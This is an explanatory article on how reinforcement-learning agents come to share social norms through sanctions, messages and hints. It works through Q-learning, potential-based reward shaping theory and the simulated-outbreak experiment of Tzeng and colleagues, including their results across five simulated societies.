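# How reinforcement-learning agents come to share social norms through sanctions, messages and hints

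## What is a social norm among learning agents, and how can it be taught?

A social norm is a rule of conduct that the members of a group share, such as keeping to one side of the road or staying at home while ill. Computer scientists study norms in multi-agent systems, which are collections of programs, called agents, that each choose their own actions in a common environment. Self-driving cars from rival firms on the same streets would form such a system. Each agent's results depend on what the others do, so all of them may do better under a rule that most of them follow. Designers can write some rules in advance, but agents that learn from experience can also arrive at a rule by reacting to one another's conduct in different ways.

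*Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) illustrates the differences between sanctions, messages and hints with a story set during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which Becka goes to a café with visible symptoms. In the first version, Alice notices and reports her for breaking the health guidance, and Becka has to go into compulsory quarantine at a designated facility. In the second, Charlie notices the symptoms, worries about his own safety, and tells Becka that roaming in public while symptomatic will land her in quarantine. In the third, David neither warns nor reports her, but turns cold when she is near. Becka takes the coldness as a reaction to her sniffling, feels guilty about having come out, and begins to worry that someone will report her.

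Alice sanctions Becka. A sanction is a punishment or reward that one agent gives another for behaviour it has observed. Becka loses some of her freedom whether or not she understands why. Charlie sends a message, which is an explicit statement that behaviour is approved or disapproved and what may follow from it. Tzeng and colleagues call this a "tell". The message takes nothing from Becka at the time, and from it she learns what she did wrong and what could happen to her as a result. David's coldness is a hint, an indirect sign of approval or disapproval whose meaning the receiver must infer. Becka may have misread David, whose mood perhaps had nothing to do with her. Bystanders can learn from all three. For example, a customer at the next table who overhears Charlie learns the rule without having to break it.

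The same signal can be both a sanction and a hint. A cold look is a clue, but it is also a small punishment because it is unpleasant, and Tzeng and colleagues count the expression of emotion among real-world sanctions. In their simulation, they keep the two apart by using the word "sanction" only for forced quarantine. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) face the same difficulty with car horns in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Drivers dislike a honk mostly because they know what honking means, and a driver may feel punished by a honk that the other driver meant only as an alert. The distinction therefore depends on whether the learner receives a loss, a statement, or a sign that needs interpreting, rather than on what the sender intended.

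### How a reinforcement learner learns

In reinforcement learning, a program learns what to do from rewards, without anyone showing it the right answer. Google DeepMind (2022) describes simulations of this kind as having two interlocking parts, a simulator and an agent. The simulator takes in the current situation and the agents' actions, and returns the next situation, what each agent observes and the reward each agent gets. The agent improves by trial and error.

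All such work uses a few common terms. The *state* is the situation the agent is in, for instance "at home, with mild symptoms". An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as staying home or visiting the café. The *reward* is a number, positive or negative, that the agent receives after acting. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

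The agents of Tzeng and colleagues use Q-learning, a standard method. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The entry is its current estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

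Here r is the reward received, s′ is the agent's new state, a′ is any action available there, and "max" takes the highest value among those actions. The bracket is therefore the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the old one. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the agent adds to its old estimate. The agent usually picks the action with the highest value, but occasionally tries another at random, since otherwise it might never discover a better one.

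In an invented example, Becka's value for visiting the café while ill is 1 and her value for staying at home is 0.7, so she goes out. Alice sanctions her by reporting her. The outing brings a reward of −1, and the best value open to her in quarantine is 0.5. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, the bracket comes to −1 + 0.45 − 1 = −1.55, and the value of the visit drops by a tenth of that, to 0.845. This is still above 0.7, so she will go again. A second report lowers the value to about 0.71 and a third to 0.58, which makes staying at home the better option if nothing else has changed. Becka therefore learns slowly and is quarantined three times, and any visit that nobody punishes may push the value back up. A message or a hint could lower the value of the visit before she is ever quarantined. Tzeng and colleagues do this by adding an extra reward or penalty to the ordinary one.

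Becka ends up staying at home because the number for staying at home is larger; the table has no entry for contagion or duty. Whether she reaches that point depends on how Alice, Charlie and David respond to her, and in a population of learners they may be changing too. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, argue that the subject is difficult because agents that meet are all adapting at the same time, which makes the resulting dynamics hard to predict from the learning rule alone.

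### Two meanings of "norm"

Hollander and Wu (2011), in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems*, found many definitions of "norm" in the literature and little agreement among them. Logicians mean an obligation or a permission, while legal theorists mean a rule that a ruling body sets and enforces. Sociologists mean a rule that a group upholds socially, and game theorists tend to mean a successful behaviour that most of a population has adopted. The difference between the sociological and game-theoretic definitions matters most for learning agents.

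In the behavioural sense, a norm is a way of acting that nearly everyone follows in similar circumstances. Tzeng and colleagues use this sense when they say that a norm has emerged once more than 90% of agents behave alike. The exact threshold is a matter of choice, and Shoham and Tennenholtz used 85% in some experiments and 95% in others.

In the enforced sense, a norm divides acts into approved and disapproved, and group members enforce the division through their reactions. Vinitsky and colleagues build this division into their agents by giving each one a classifier (a component that assigns things to categories) that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what another agent is doing. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) likewise uses the word only for patterns of behaviour that conventional sanctioning supports. The political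 scientist Robert Axelrod's 1986 definition combines both senses: a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and others often punish them when they are seen not to.

A population can share a behavior without disapproving of agents who deviate from it. In *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008) placed 225 learners on a 15-by-15 grid and had them repeatedly meet in pairs, each choosing to drive on the left or the right. Two drivers who chose the same side got 4 points each, and two who chose differently lost 1 point each. Agents choosing at random would average 1.5 points. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a norm as established once the average reached 3.5, which corresponds to drivers choosing the same side in nine meetings out of ten. Populations of Q-learners reached that average in about 100 iterations,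 and over many runs they settled on left and right about equally often.

No agent in that game can punish, warn or show disapproval of another. A driver who takes the wrong side loses points because of the collision, and the oncoming driver loses just as many. On an empty road the same driver would lose nothing, because there is nobody to collide with and the other agents have no preference between left and right. Becka, by contrast, is already infected and may benefit from going to the café. Most of the harm falls on other people, so if they want her to stay away, they have to give her a reason.

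The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from conventions by people's expectations (summarised in Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*). A person follows a social norm because she expects enough others to follow it and believes that they think she should too, and may sanction her if she does not. With a convention, she does not expect sanctions. Even if most agents in an experiment conform, that alone does not show whether they are following an enforced norm or a habit that happens to benefit them. To find out, a researcher has to observe how the other agents respond when one deviates, preferably in a way that does the others no harm.

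A norm in either sense can be bad, and a group that teaches its norms efficiently will teach the bad ones efficiently too. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that real norms may entrench inefficient arrangements or discriminate unfairly against a class of people, and that some are "silly rules", neither harmful nor helpful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* adds that some norms persist despite being widely unpopular.

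### Writing a norm down

To determine whether an agent has broken a norm, a program needs the norm in a form it can check. Tzeng and colleagues define each norm by four elements. The *subject* is the agent whom the norm binds, and the *object* is the agent with respect to whom the norm arises. The *antecedent* is the condition under which the norm applies, and the *consequent* is the condition that determines whether the subject has kept it. They use two types of norm, and the example of each is from their simulated outbreak, in which agents move between home, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic.

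| | Prohibition | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | infected agent | infected agent |
| Object | healthy agent | healthy agent |
| Antecedent | observed health is mild or critical | actual health is mild or critical |
| Consequent | location is park, café or clinic | location is home |

"Mild" and "critical" refer to the severity of the symptoms. The consequent has opposite effects in the two columns. An agent violates the prohibition when the antecedent and consequent both hold, that is, when it looks ill and is in a public place. It satisfies the commitment when the consequent holds and violates it otherwise. The only places are the park, the café, the clinic and home, so "not in the park, the café or the clinic" means "at home", and the two norms look like the same rule.

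They are not quite the same, because one depends on how healthy an agent looks and the other on its actual health. Agents in the simulation see each other's health imperfectly. A healthy agent appears ill one time in five, and Tzeng and colleagues give the example of someone whose eyes are watering from pepper. An infected agent without symptoms appears mildly ill half the time. Others in the café could disapprove of either agent, even though the commitment in the right-hand column doesn't require either to do anything.

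A message has a similar if-then form. In the simulation's notation, an observer might tell another agent that if its observed health is critical and its location is the café, then punishment follows. To send this message, the observer must be able to state the rule. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* separates explicit norms, which go with reasons that people can put into words, from implicit ones. This distinction affects which norms each channel can convey. Charlie can warn Becka only about a rule he can formulate, but David could turn cold when someone breaks a rule he has never put into words. A Q-learner can also conform to a norm it can't state, since it holds only a set of values for actions.

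### Imposed and emergent norms

An authority may create and enforce a norm, which Hollander and Wu call Type I, or a norm may grow out of regularities in how agents interact, together with a mutual belief that the behaviour is right, which they call Type II. Imposing a rule is simpler when the designer knows what the agents will face. Shoham and Tennenholtz give three reasons why this often fails: the designer may not know the society's characteristics, those characteristics may change, and working out every rule in advance may take too much computation. In their example, a group of factory robots has been running for five years when new parts arrive for assembly. The robots can join the parts with either of two attachment widgets, both introduced only three years ago. Either will do, but if two robots choose differently, fitting their pieces together becomes costly. The original designer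 could not have specified which widget to use, because neither was on the market yet, but could have given the robots a general procedure for settling on one option among several.

Many systems combine these routes. Darius and colleagues describe a hybrid approach, in which designers give the agents some norms at the start and let others develop through interaction. The simulated outbreak fits that description. Tzeng and colleagues put the prohibition in the table at the outset, and they report that the commitment to stay at home emerged. Since the two demand nearly the same conduct, the agents in this instance learned to comply with a rule that the designers had already written, and "emergence" here means that compliance passed 90%. In one of the simulated societies, more than 90% of the agents took the vaccine although no rule called for it, because it was to their advantage. That regularity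 arose without a designer's instruction, but it is a norm only in the behavioural sense, because the agents had no rule by which to disapprove of the unvaccinated.

### Earlier work

Simulations of such processes go back to Axelrod's norms game of 1986, which Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt from his description. Twenty agents get chances to defect. A defector gains 3 points and every other agent loses 1. Any agent that sees the defection may punish it, which takes 9 points from the defector and 2 from the punisher. Agents do not learn within their lifetimes; the next generation copies the more successful strategies, with occasional mutations. Because punishers lose points, agents become less willing to punish and the norm collapses. Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who let defectors off, and he concluded that it could prevent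 defection if the starting conditions were favourable. Galan and Izquierdo ran the model for longer and found that, with Axelrod's own settings, metanorms fail to prevent defection most of the time, though a separate replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported the original. Shoham and Tennenholtz let agents adapt within their lifetimes. Under their "highest cumulative reward" rule, an agent switches to another action when that action has earned it more in total over its recent encounters than its current one. They proved that in a class of two-player games that includes choosing a side of the road, a population following this rule will settle on a single convention with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, given enough encounters, and will then never leave it. Sen and Airiau, in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, then studied agents that learn a policy over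 repeated games with many different partners, whereas earlier work on learning in games had mostly kept the opponent fixed. The field thus included punishment and learning from one's own payoffs from the start, but none of these models let an agent warn another or turn cold towards it.

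## How do a sanction, a message and a hint each change what an agent learns?

A Q-learner changes its behavior only when the values in its table change, so a sanction, a message or a hint must affect those values to have any effect on behavior. Each update depends on the expression r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a), which a signal can affect in only a few ways. The signal can change the reward r or the next state s′, or the designer can add a term for it to the expression.

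### Where each signal enters the update

A sanction changes both the reward r and the next state s′. In Tzeng and colleagues' simulated outbreak, forced quarantine adds −1 to r. It also sends the offender home for the next few steps, so the offender updates towards the value of a state in which it cannot go shopping or hiking. The loss comes after the act, and only if another agent notices and reacts.

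A message changes neither r nor s′, so Becka is still sitting in the café after Charlie's message. Tzeng and colleagues therefore replace r with r + F, where F is called a *shaping reward*. The agent treats the message as a possible future sanction and gives it a fraction of a real sanction's value. That fraction is the certainty weight, κ (kappa), which Tzeng and colleagues set at 0.5 for messages and 0.3 for hints. They weight hints less because a message specifies which act brings which consequence, whereas the receiver of a hint has to work it out. They chose both values empirically and report that the trends in their results hold when the parameters change.

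The meaning of κ is not entirely clear. Tzeng and colleagues define it as the probability of a sanction, but also describe it as a share of the sanction's weight. In the slides for her doctoral defence, *Human Centricity and Norm Awareness in Cognitive Systems*, Tzeng (2023) calls it the "certainty" of a potential reward. All three descriptions lead to the same multiplication, at least while the agent cares only about averages.

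Like a message, a hint stands for a possible sanction, but it also immediately adds 0.5 to the agent's reward if it shows approval or subtracts 0.5 if it shows disapproval. Tzeng and colleagues call this immediate part an expressed emotion. It affects Becka's reward even if she never works out why David is being cold.

Suppose, for example, visiting the café while ill is worth 0.25 more to Becka than staying at home, and nothing beyond the outing itself matters. These payoffs are invented, but the rates and weights come from the experiment. A sanction of −1 follows 20% of the time, and a message or a hint follows 18% of the time.

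| Signals Becka may receive | Calculation | Value of going out, relative to home |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Sanctions | 0.25 − 0.20 × 1 | +0.05 |
| Sanctions and messages | 0.05 − 0.18 × 0.5 | −0.04 |
| Sanctions and hints, possible sanction only | 0.05 − 0.18 × 0.3 | −0.004 |
| Sanctions and hints, with the immediate 0.5 | 0.05 − 0.18 × (0.3 + 0.5) | −0.094 |

Becka ends up doing whatever has the higher value. At this rate, sanctions alone do not stop her going out, but adding messages keeps her at home. The possible sanction behind a hint is barely enough by itself to keep her at home; if going out were worth 0.26 more than staying home, instead of 0.25, she would go. When the hint's immediate unpleasantness of 0.5 is included, a hint lowers the value of going out by more than a message does, and most of that reduction comes from the unpleasantness rather than from anything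 Becka infers.

An agent approaches these long-run averages slowly. Tzeng and colleagues set the learning rate α at 0.001, so in this one-step example each outing closes, on average, a thousandth of the gap between an entry and its long-run value. Closing half the gap takes about 690 outings. No single agent has to make them all, because the experiment uses parameter sharing, which means training many agents with one common set of learned values. Tzeng and colleagues justify the sharing by the role of bystanders, but it passes what Becka learns from her quarantine to an agent that was at home all day as well as to a customer sitting near her.

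### A warning as information and as incentive

Charlie has told Becka about a penalty that other people impose, but he has not penalized her himself. The calculation above treats his message as a penalty of 0.5, yet it isn't obvious that she should lower the value of the outing at all.

Suppose she has been out often enough to know that one visit in five ends in quarantine. Her table already contains the 0.20, so his warning gives her no new information, and subtracting a further 0.09 for the message counts the same punishment twice. Now suppose instead that she has never heard of quarantine. An accurate warning should then lower her estimate to +0.05, where experience would eventually have brought it, and she would still go out. She stays at home only if she overestimates the risk or minds the warning itself. In this example κ, read as a probability, does make her overestimate the risk,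 because it puts the chance of a sanction at one half when the true chance is one fifth.

A message can therefore act as *information* or as an *incentive*. Information corrects the agent's estimate of rewards that will come anyway, so the agent reaches the same conclusion it would have reached from experience, but sooner. An incentive is itself an additional reward or penalty, so it can lead the agent to a different conclusion. In a single run the two may look identical, because in both cases Becka stops going to the café soon after Charlie speaks to her. The difference shows when sanctions are too rare to deter her, because information alone won't stop her then, but an incentive still can.

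The exact form of the shaping reward determines which of the two a programmer has built. Theorems, most of them older than the work on norms, distinguish the cases.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Designers often add rewards to speed up learning. In a simulated football match, a player rewarded only when somebody scores will take a very long time to discover which of its earlier moves helped, so the designer may add a small reward for getting the ball. But the agent may then learn to collect the added rewards instead of scoring. In the usual example, from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), an agent riding a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for progress towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles.

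Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and on every step adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent receives the discounted potential of a state when it arrives and gives the potential back when it leaves. If it passes through states with potentials Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on, the first step adds γΦ₁ − Φ₀. The second adds γΦ₂ − Φ₁, which is discounted to γ²Φ₂ − γΦ₁ because it comes one step later. The γΦ₁ terms cancel, and each later potential cancels in the same way, leaving only −Φ₀. The starting state is the same whatever the agent does, so the addition changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

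Suppose that being in the café while ill has a potential of −1 and being at home has a potential of 0, with γ at 0.9. Going in gives Becka a reward of −0.9. Coming out gives her a reward of 1, which is worth 0.9 when discounted to the moment she goes in. The second reward fully offsets the entry penalty, even though that penalty looks like a fine on its own.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward, apart from a rescaling of the original, makes an inferior policy look best in some environments. Such a reward need not do harm, or even change anything, in a particular case. A penalty of 0.01 on café visits would break the cancelling pattern and still leave Becka going out. But the designer no longer has a guarantee and has to check. The designer may also want the policy to change. Rakhshandehroo and Coombs (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic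 Simulations*, report that agents in their simulated epidemic learned to comply most with protective measures under a reward design they call a "potential field". Despite the similar name, a reward of that kind need not have the cancelling form, and the fact that compliance depended on the reward design suggests that the reward acted as an incentive.

The cancelling form has a second description, due to Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. With the shaping reward included, the bracket in the update can be regrouped as

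r + γ [ max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) ] − [ Q(s, a) + Φ(s) ].

Each Q now has a Φ added to it. An agent that received no shaping reward but started with Φ(s) added to each entry in its table would compute the same correction at every step. The two agents would also behave alike, as long as they choose actions by the differences between values within a state. Potential-based shaping thus has the same effect on later learning as giving the agent different initial value estimates.

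### Advice about actions

A potential that depends only on the state can tell Becka that the café is a bad place for her to be. Much normative advice concerns acts, though: "don't go out today" singles out one option among several in the same state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to potentials that depend on the action as well, with the shaping reward

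F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

The terms cancel as before and leave −Φ(s₀, a₀). This time the remainder matters, because the agent is about to choose a₀. If going out has a potential of −1 and staying at home has a potential of 0, the shaped table ends up overvaluing the outing by 1. An agent that took the highest entry would then be biased towards going out, which the advice was against. To correct this, the agent adds the potential back when choosing and picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). The advice then biases the agent's early choices, and its influence fades as the agent gains experience.

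Under that rule, an exact message can affect Becka in two ways, depending on how often others punish her. With the earlier payoffs but sanctions after 30% of outings, going out is worth 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 relative to staying home. If Becka started from a value of +0.25, with α at 0.001, she would need around 1,790 outings before staying home had the higher value in her table. A message that started her at −0.05 would spare her all of those outings, along with more than 500 quarantines.

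At the original rate of 20%, the true value of the outing is +0.05. If the message sets her initial estimate to −0.04, each outing raises it, and after nearly 590 outings it crosses zero and she goes back to the café for good. Until then she goes out only through random exploration, because staying at home has the higher value in her table. A lone learner that tried the outing once in every twenty steps would need almost 12,000 steps. An observer who stopped watching earlier would probably conclude that the warning had worked. The theorem describes where learning ends, which a finite simulation may not reach.

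A purely informative message can help an agent learn a norm faster when sanctions already make compliance worthwhile, and it can delay misconduct when they don't. It cannot make a lone learner comply permanently against its own interest. If messages in an experiment seem to do that, either they are acting as incentives or the agents have not finished learning.

### Many agents learning at once

Becka's rewards depend on what other agents do, so no single policy is best regardless of theirs. The usual substitute is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent could do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that state-based shaping of the exact form leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive it. Their argument uses the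 same cancelling sum. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping subtracts the same Φ₀ from the return of every policy that one agent might adopt, so its best reply does not change.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) also proved the converse in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. An added reward that lacks the potential-based form may change the equilibria of some game.

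A lone Q-learner, given enough experience, finds the best policy from any starting point, so shaping affects only how long it takes. But a group of learners may have several equilibria, and which one it reaches depends on what the agents happened to try early on. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a small game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, both agents then pick *a* or *b*. If they match, they get 10, and if they differ, they lose 10. Taking the safe route is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky route and matching on either *a* or *b*. Mismatching is not, because the first agent would do better to switch to the safe route.

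Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times, for 100,000 rounds each time. Without shaping, the agents learned to take the risky route and match in 72% of runs. When the potentials were highest for the state in which the agents match, they did so every time. When the potentials were highest for the mismatch, the agents never settled on matching or mismatching. They settled on the safe route in about 10,000 rounds, whereas unshaped agents took 29,000 to settle on any outcome. This bad advice lowered their payoff by one point, from 10 to 9. Devlin and Kudenko then tried bonuses that the agents could keep, including 30 for reaching the mismatch. Under this bad incentive, the agents learned to mismatch, which is not an equilibrium of the original game, because a bonus of 30 minus a loss of 10 is more than any other outcome pays.

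For norms, the result means that informative messages play a larger role than they do with a single learner. In the driving game of Mukherjee and colleagues, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and messages in favour of the left might well lead a population to choose it without changing anyone's payoffs. But when only one outing in five leads to quarantine, going out is Becka's best reply to what the others are doing, and no exact shaping will make staying at home an equilibrium. Messages might help indirectly if they persuaded other agents to punish more, because a society in which everybody reports the sick could be an equilibrium, as could one in which nobody does. However, Tzeng and colleagues set the rates of sanctions, messages and hints in advance, so their agents never learn whether to punish.

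The guarantees also hold in one more realistic case, where messages arrive while an agent is learning and change the potentials. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that potentials may change over time without altering a lone agent's best policy or the equilibria of a group, provided that the agent gives back, on leaving a state, the same potential that it received on arriving. If Charlie gives Becka news while she is in the café, for example, she must still give back the potential she received when she entered. They illustrated the result with random potentials that never settle. Changing potentials are not equivalent to different initial beliefs, however, because a starting table cannot contain news that has yet to arrive.

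Other extensions are less certain. Devlin and Kudenko wrote in 2011 that they expected the equilibria to survive when agents in groups receive advice about actions, but they did not prove it. They expected something similar for agents that see their surroundings imperfectly, but warned that an unsuitable potential may then keep the agents from settling at all. Both cases apply to the simulated outbreak, where the potentials depend on actions and the agents misjudge one another's health.

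### The formula in the outbreak paper

Tzeng and colleagues define their shaping reward as a difference of potentials, and print it as

F(s, a, s′, a′) = γκΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

If κ were 1, this would be the formula of Wiewiora and colleagues. But κ is 0.5 or 0.3, and it multiplies only one of the two potentials. The formula therefore adds a fraction of the next potential to the agent's reward and subtracts all of the current one.

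Adding up the steps shows the effect. The step at time t contributes γᵗ(γκΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ). Each potential after the first therefore appears once with weight κγᵗ and once with weight −γᵗ, and the two no longer cancel. The total is

−Φ₀ − (1 − κ) Σ γᵗΦₜ, with t running from 1.

The sum on the right depends on everything the agent does afterwards, so the theorem does not apply. The sum also has the wrong sign, because a warning of punishment has a negative potential and the minus sign turns it into a gain.

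Suppose Φ is −1 for being in the café while ill and 0 otherwise, γ is 0.9, and the hint's κ is 0.3. Going in adds 0.9 × 0.3 × (−1) = −0.27. Leaving adds −(−1) = +1, which is discounted to 0.9 at the time of entry, so the visit earns Becka a net +0.63. If she stays for a second step, the total rises to about 1.20. For a message, with κ at 0.5, the visit earns +0.45. The bonus grows as the signal becomes less certain and vanishes only when κ reaches 1. Praise causes the same problem in reverse. If staying at home has a potential of +1, each further step at home under a hint reduces the agent's reward by 0.73.

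In the invented example, where a hint follows 18% of outings, the printed formula would add about 0.11 to the value of going out. Becka's +0.05 would rise to +0.16 instead of falling to −0.004. The immediate 0.5 counts against going out, but it is smaller than 0.63, so a cold look would leave her a net 0.13 better off for having gone.

Tzeng and colleagues probably did not intend this, and either of two small changes to the formula would make it more sensible. If κ multiplied both potentials, the shaping reward would again have the exact form, with κΦ as the potential. If the agent lost κ times the sanction and never got it back, the hint would be a small fine, as in the table of Becka's options. The three versions are compared below, using the same numbers as before.

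| How κ enters | Going in | Leaving | Net, discounted | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the next potential only (as printed) | −0.27 | +1.00 | +0.63 | Rewards the violation |
| On both potentials | −0.27 | +0.30 | 0 | Information: speeds learning |
| As a plain penalty | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | Incentive: deters the violation |

The agents' observed behaviour does not show which version is correct. Agents that received hints learned to stay at home when infected, which would be surprising if they were rewarded for going out. But they also faced quarantine and a penalty for their own guilt at breaking the norm, and these may have outweighed any such reward.

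Including the action in Φ(s, a) creates another difficulty. Under the scheme of Wiewiora and colleagues, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action, or it will favour whatever the advice condemns, even when κ is 1. Tzeng and colleagues write that an agent maximises its "actual and possible payoff". That phrase could describe such a rule, with Q as the actual payoff and Φ as the possible one, but they do not state one explicitly.

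The position of κ is probably not a typesetting error, because Tzeng's slides from the previous August print the formula the same way. The program may still have done something different. Tzeng and colleagues list a public GitHub repository for the simulation, and its code would show whether κ multiplies one potential or both, and whether the agents add Φ back before they act.

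## What happened when the three channels were compared in a simulated outbreak?

The simulated populations ended up in very different states, whatever form the shaping reward took in the code. Tzeng and colleagues presented the experiment in Auckland in May 2024 at AAMAS, an international conference on multi-agent systems. They wanted to know how adding hints and messages to sanctions affects the emergence of a norm. They used the name Nest (from "Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch") for both their framework and the one simulated population, or society, whose agents learn from hints. Below, Nest means that society. Tzeng also reports the experiment, with the same figures, in a chapter of her dissertation, *Understanding the Interplay of Social Signals and Values in Norm Emergence* (2023), where she calls the society Ness.

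### The town and the disease

A run starts with 100 agents, 30 of them infected. At every step, each agent stays at home or goes to the park, the café or the vaccination clinic. These places suit the goals of resting, hiking, shopping and getting vaccinated, respectively. Each agent lives alone, so one that stays at home meets nobody. Elsewhere, every pair of agents in the same place is equally likely to interact. After all the agents have moved, they judge what they have seen and react to it in view of anyone else in the same place.

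A healthy agent that meets an infected one has an 80% chance of catching the disease, or 40% if vaccinated. A newly infected agent has no symptoms. At each step after that, it randomly gets worse, recovers or stays the same. The chances for an unvaccinated agent away from home are as follows.

| Stage | Gets worse | Recovers |
|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | 36% (to mild) | 20% |
| Mild | 1% (to critical) | 10% |
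| Critical | 20% (dies) | 5% |

In the simulation, vaccination halves the chances of getting worse, and staying at home doubles the chances of recovering. Tzeng and colleagues based the course of the disease on a 2020 paper by Poletti and colleagues about how often COVID-19 infections cause symptoms or critical illness. They chose the high infection rate to represent a more infectious variant and to speed up the simulation, and they say they did not aim to model contagion realistically.

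An unvaccinated agent that keeps going out after infection has a 64% chance (36 in 56) of developing symptoms. Of the agents with symptoms, 9% become critical, and 80% of critical agents die. Multiplying these chances gives about one death in 21 infections. Staying at home throughout lowers this to about one in 66. Vaccination has the same effect, because halving the chance of getting worse and doubling the chance of recovering change the odds by the same factor. An agent that does both dies in about one infection out of 264.

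An agent can face these seemingly small risks many times. The model has no immune state, and Tzeng's defence slides count recovered agents among the healthy, so an agent that recovers can catch the disease again. Over 2,000 steps, an agent's survival depends mostly on how often it catches the disease.

Agents can judge one another's health only by appearance. Besides raising the false alarms described earlier, they mistake an agent with mild symptoms for a healthy one 30% of the time, and an agent with critical symptoms 10% of the time. Agents enforcing the prohibition that Tzeng and colleagues supplied at the start may therefore quarantine a healthy agent or let a mildly ill one finish its shopping.

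### What an agent gains and loses

Tzeng and colleagues divide rewards into extrinsic ones, which come from the environment, and intrinsic ones, which come from the agent's own state.

| Event | Reward | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Dying | −2 | Extrinsic |
| Forced quarantine | −1 | Extrinsic |
| Reaching or missing its goal | +1 or −1 | Intrinsic |
| Its own pleasure or guilt at keeping or breaking the norm | +0.5 or −0.5 | Intrinsic |
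| Others' approval or disapproval | +0.5 or −0.5 | Extrinsic |

Agents lose reward for dying, but not for illness itself or for infecting someone else, so the only incentives to consider others come from the last two rows or from quarantine.

Suppose Becka has mild symptoms and her goal is to shop. If she stays at home, she loses 1 for missing her goal and gains 0.5 for following the norm, a total of −0.5. If she goes to the café, she gains 1 and loses 0.5 in guilt, a total of 0.5. If another customer then has her quarantined, she loses 1 more and ends that step with −0.5, the same as if she had stayed at home. If nobody reacts, she is a full point better off than at home. Quarantine also keeps her at home for the next few steps, but she would have stayed there anyway if she had followed the norm.

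The rewards for a single encounter therefore do not explain why an agent that wants to shop would isolate. Several customers may react to Becka in the same step, adding to her penalties, or the small risk of death may matter more than it seems to. Her goal may also sometimes be to rest, and then she loses nothing by staying in. Tzeng and colleagues do not report how often agents have each goal, or how much each kind of reward contributed to what they learned.

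### The five societies

Each society has 100 agents who share the same mix of reactions, and the societies differ only in that mix. In Primitive, agents pursue their own goals and don't react to one another. In Penalty, healthy agents can force a visibly ill one into quarantine. The other three societies each keep quarantine at a lower probability and add one softer reaction. The table gives the probability of each reaction.

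| Society | Sanction | Message | Expressed emotion | Hint | No reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Penalty | 38% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Tell | 20% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Emote | 20% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 62% |
| Nest | 20% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 62% |

In Tell, a healthy agent that meets an infected one in public may warn it of the rule and the punishment. In Emote, which Tzeng and colleagues adapted from their earlier study of agents in a queue, the healthy agent may show disapproval instead, and the offender may also feel guilty. In Nest, disapproval carries the same penalty as in Emote, but the offender also takes it as a sign that it may be quarantined. No society uses all three channels, because Nest has no messages.

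Tzeng and colleagues held the share of "no reaction" at 62% in the last four societies because an agent that hears from others more often has more to learn from. They describe this as balancing the amount of information, but it balances only how often agents get a reaction. A quarantine order, which takes 1 from the agent, and a cold look, which takes 0.5, each count as one reaction. They also set the probability of a sanction at 50% for an agent with mild symptoms and 80% for one with critical symptoms, but do not explain how those rates combine with the 20% or 38% in the table.

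The agents trained for 100,000 steps, the length of fifty simulated worlds of 2,000 steps each. Every society stabilized within 1,500 steps of a world's start. The results are averages over 20 runs, measured after that point.

### Results

| | Primitive | Penalty | Tell | Emote | Nest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 46.3% | 77.6% | 76.3% | 67.1% | 97.5% |
| Infected | 13.3% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
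| Dead | 41.0% | 19.8% | 20.8% | 29.1% | 2.1% |
| Average number of infections | 48.3 | 13.8 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 2.1 |
| Vaccinated | 82.4% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 32.7% | 93.6% |
| Infected agents at home | 61% | 96% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
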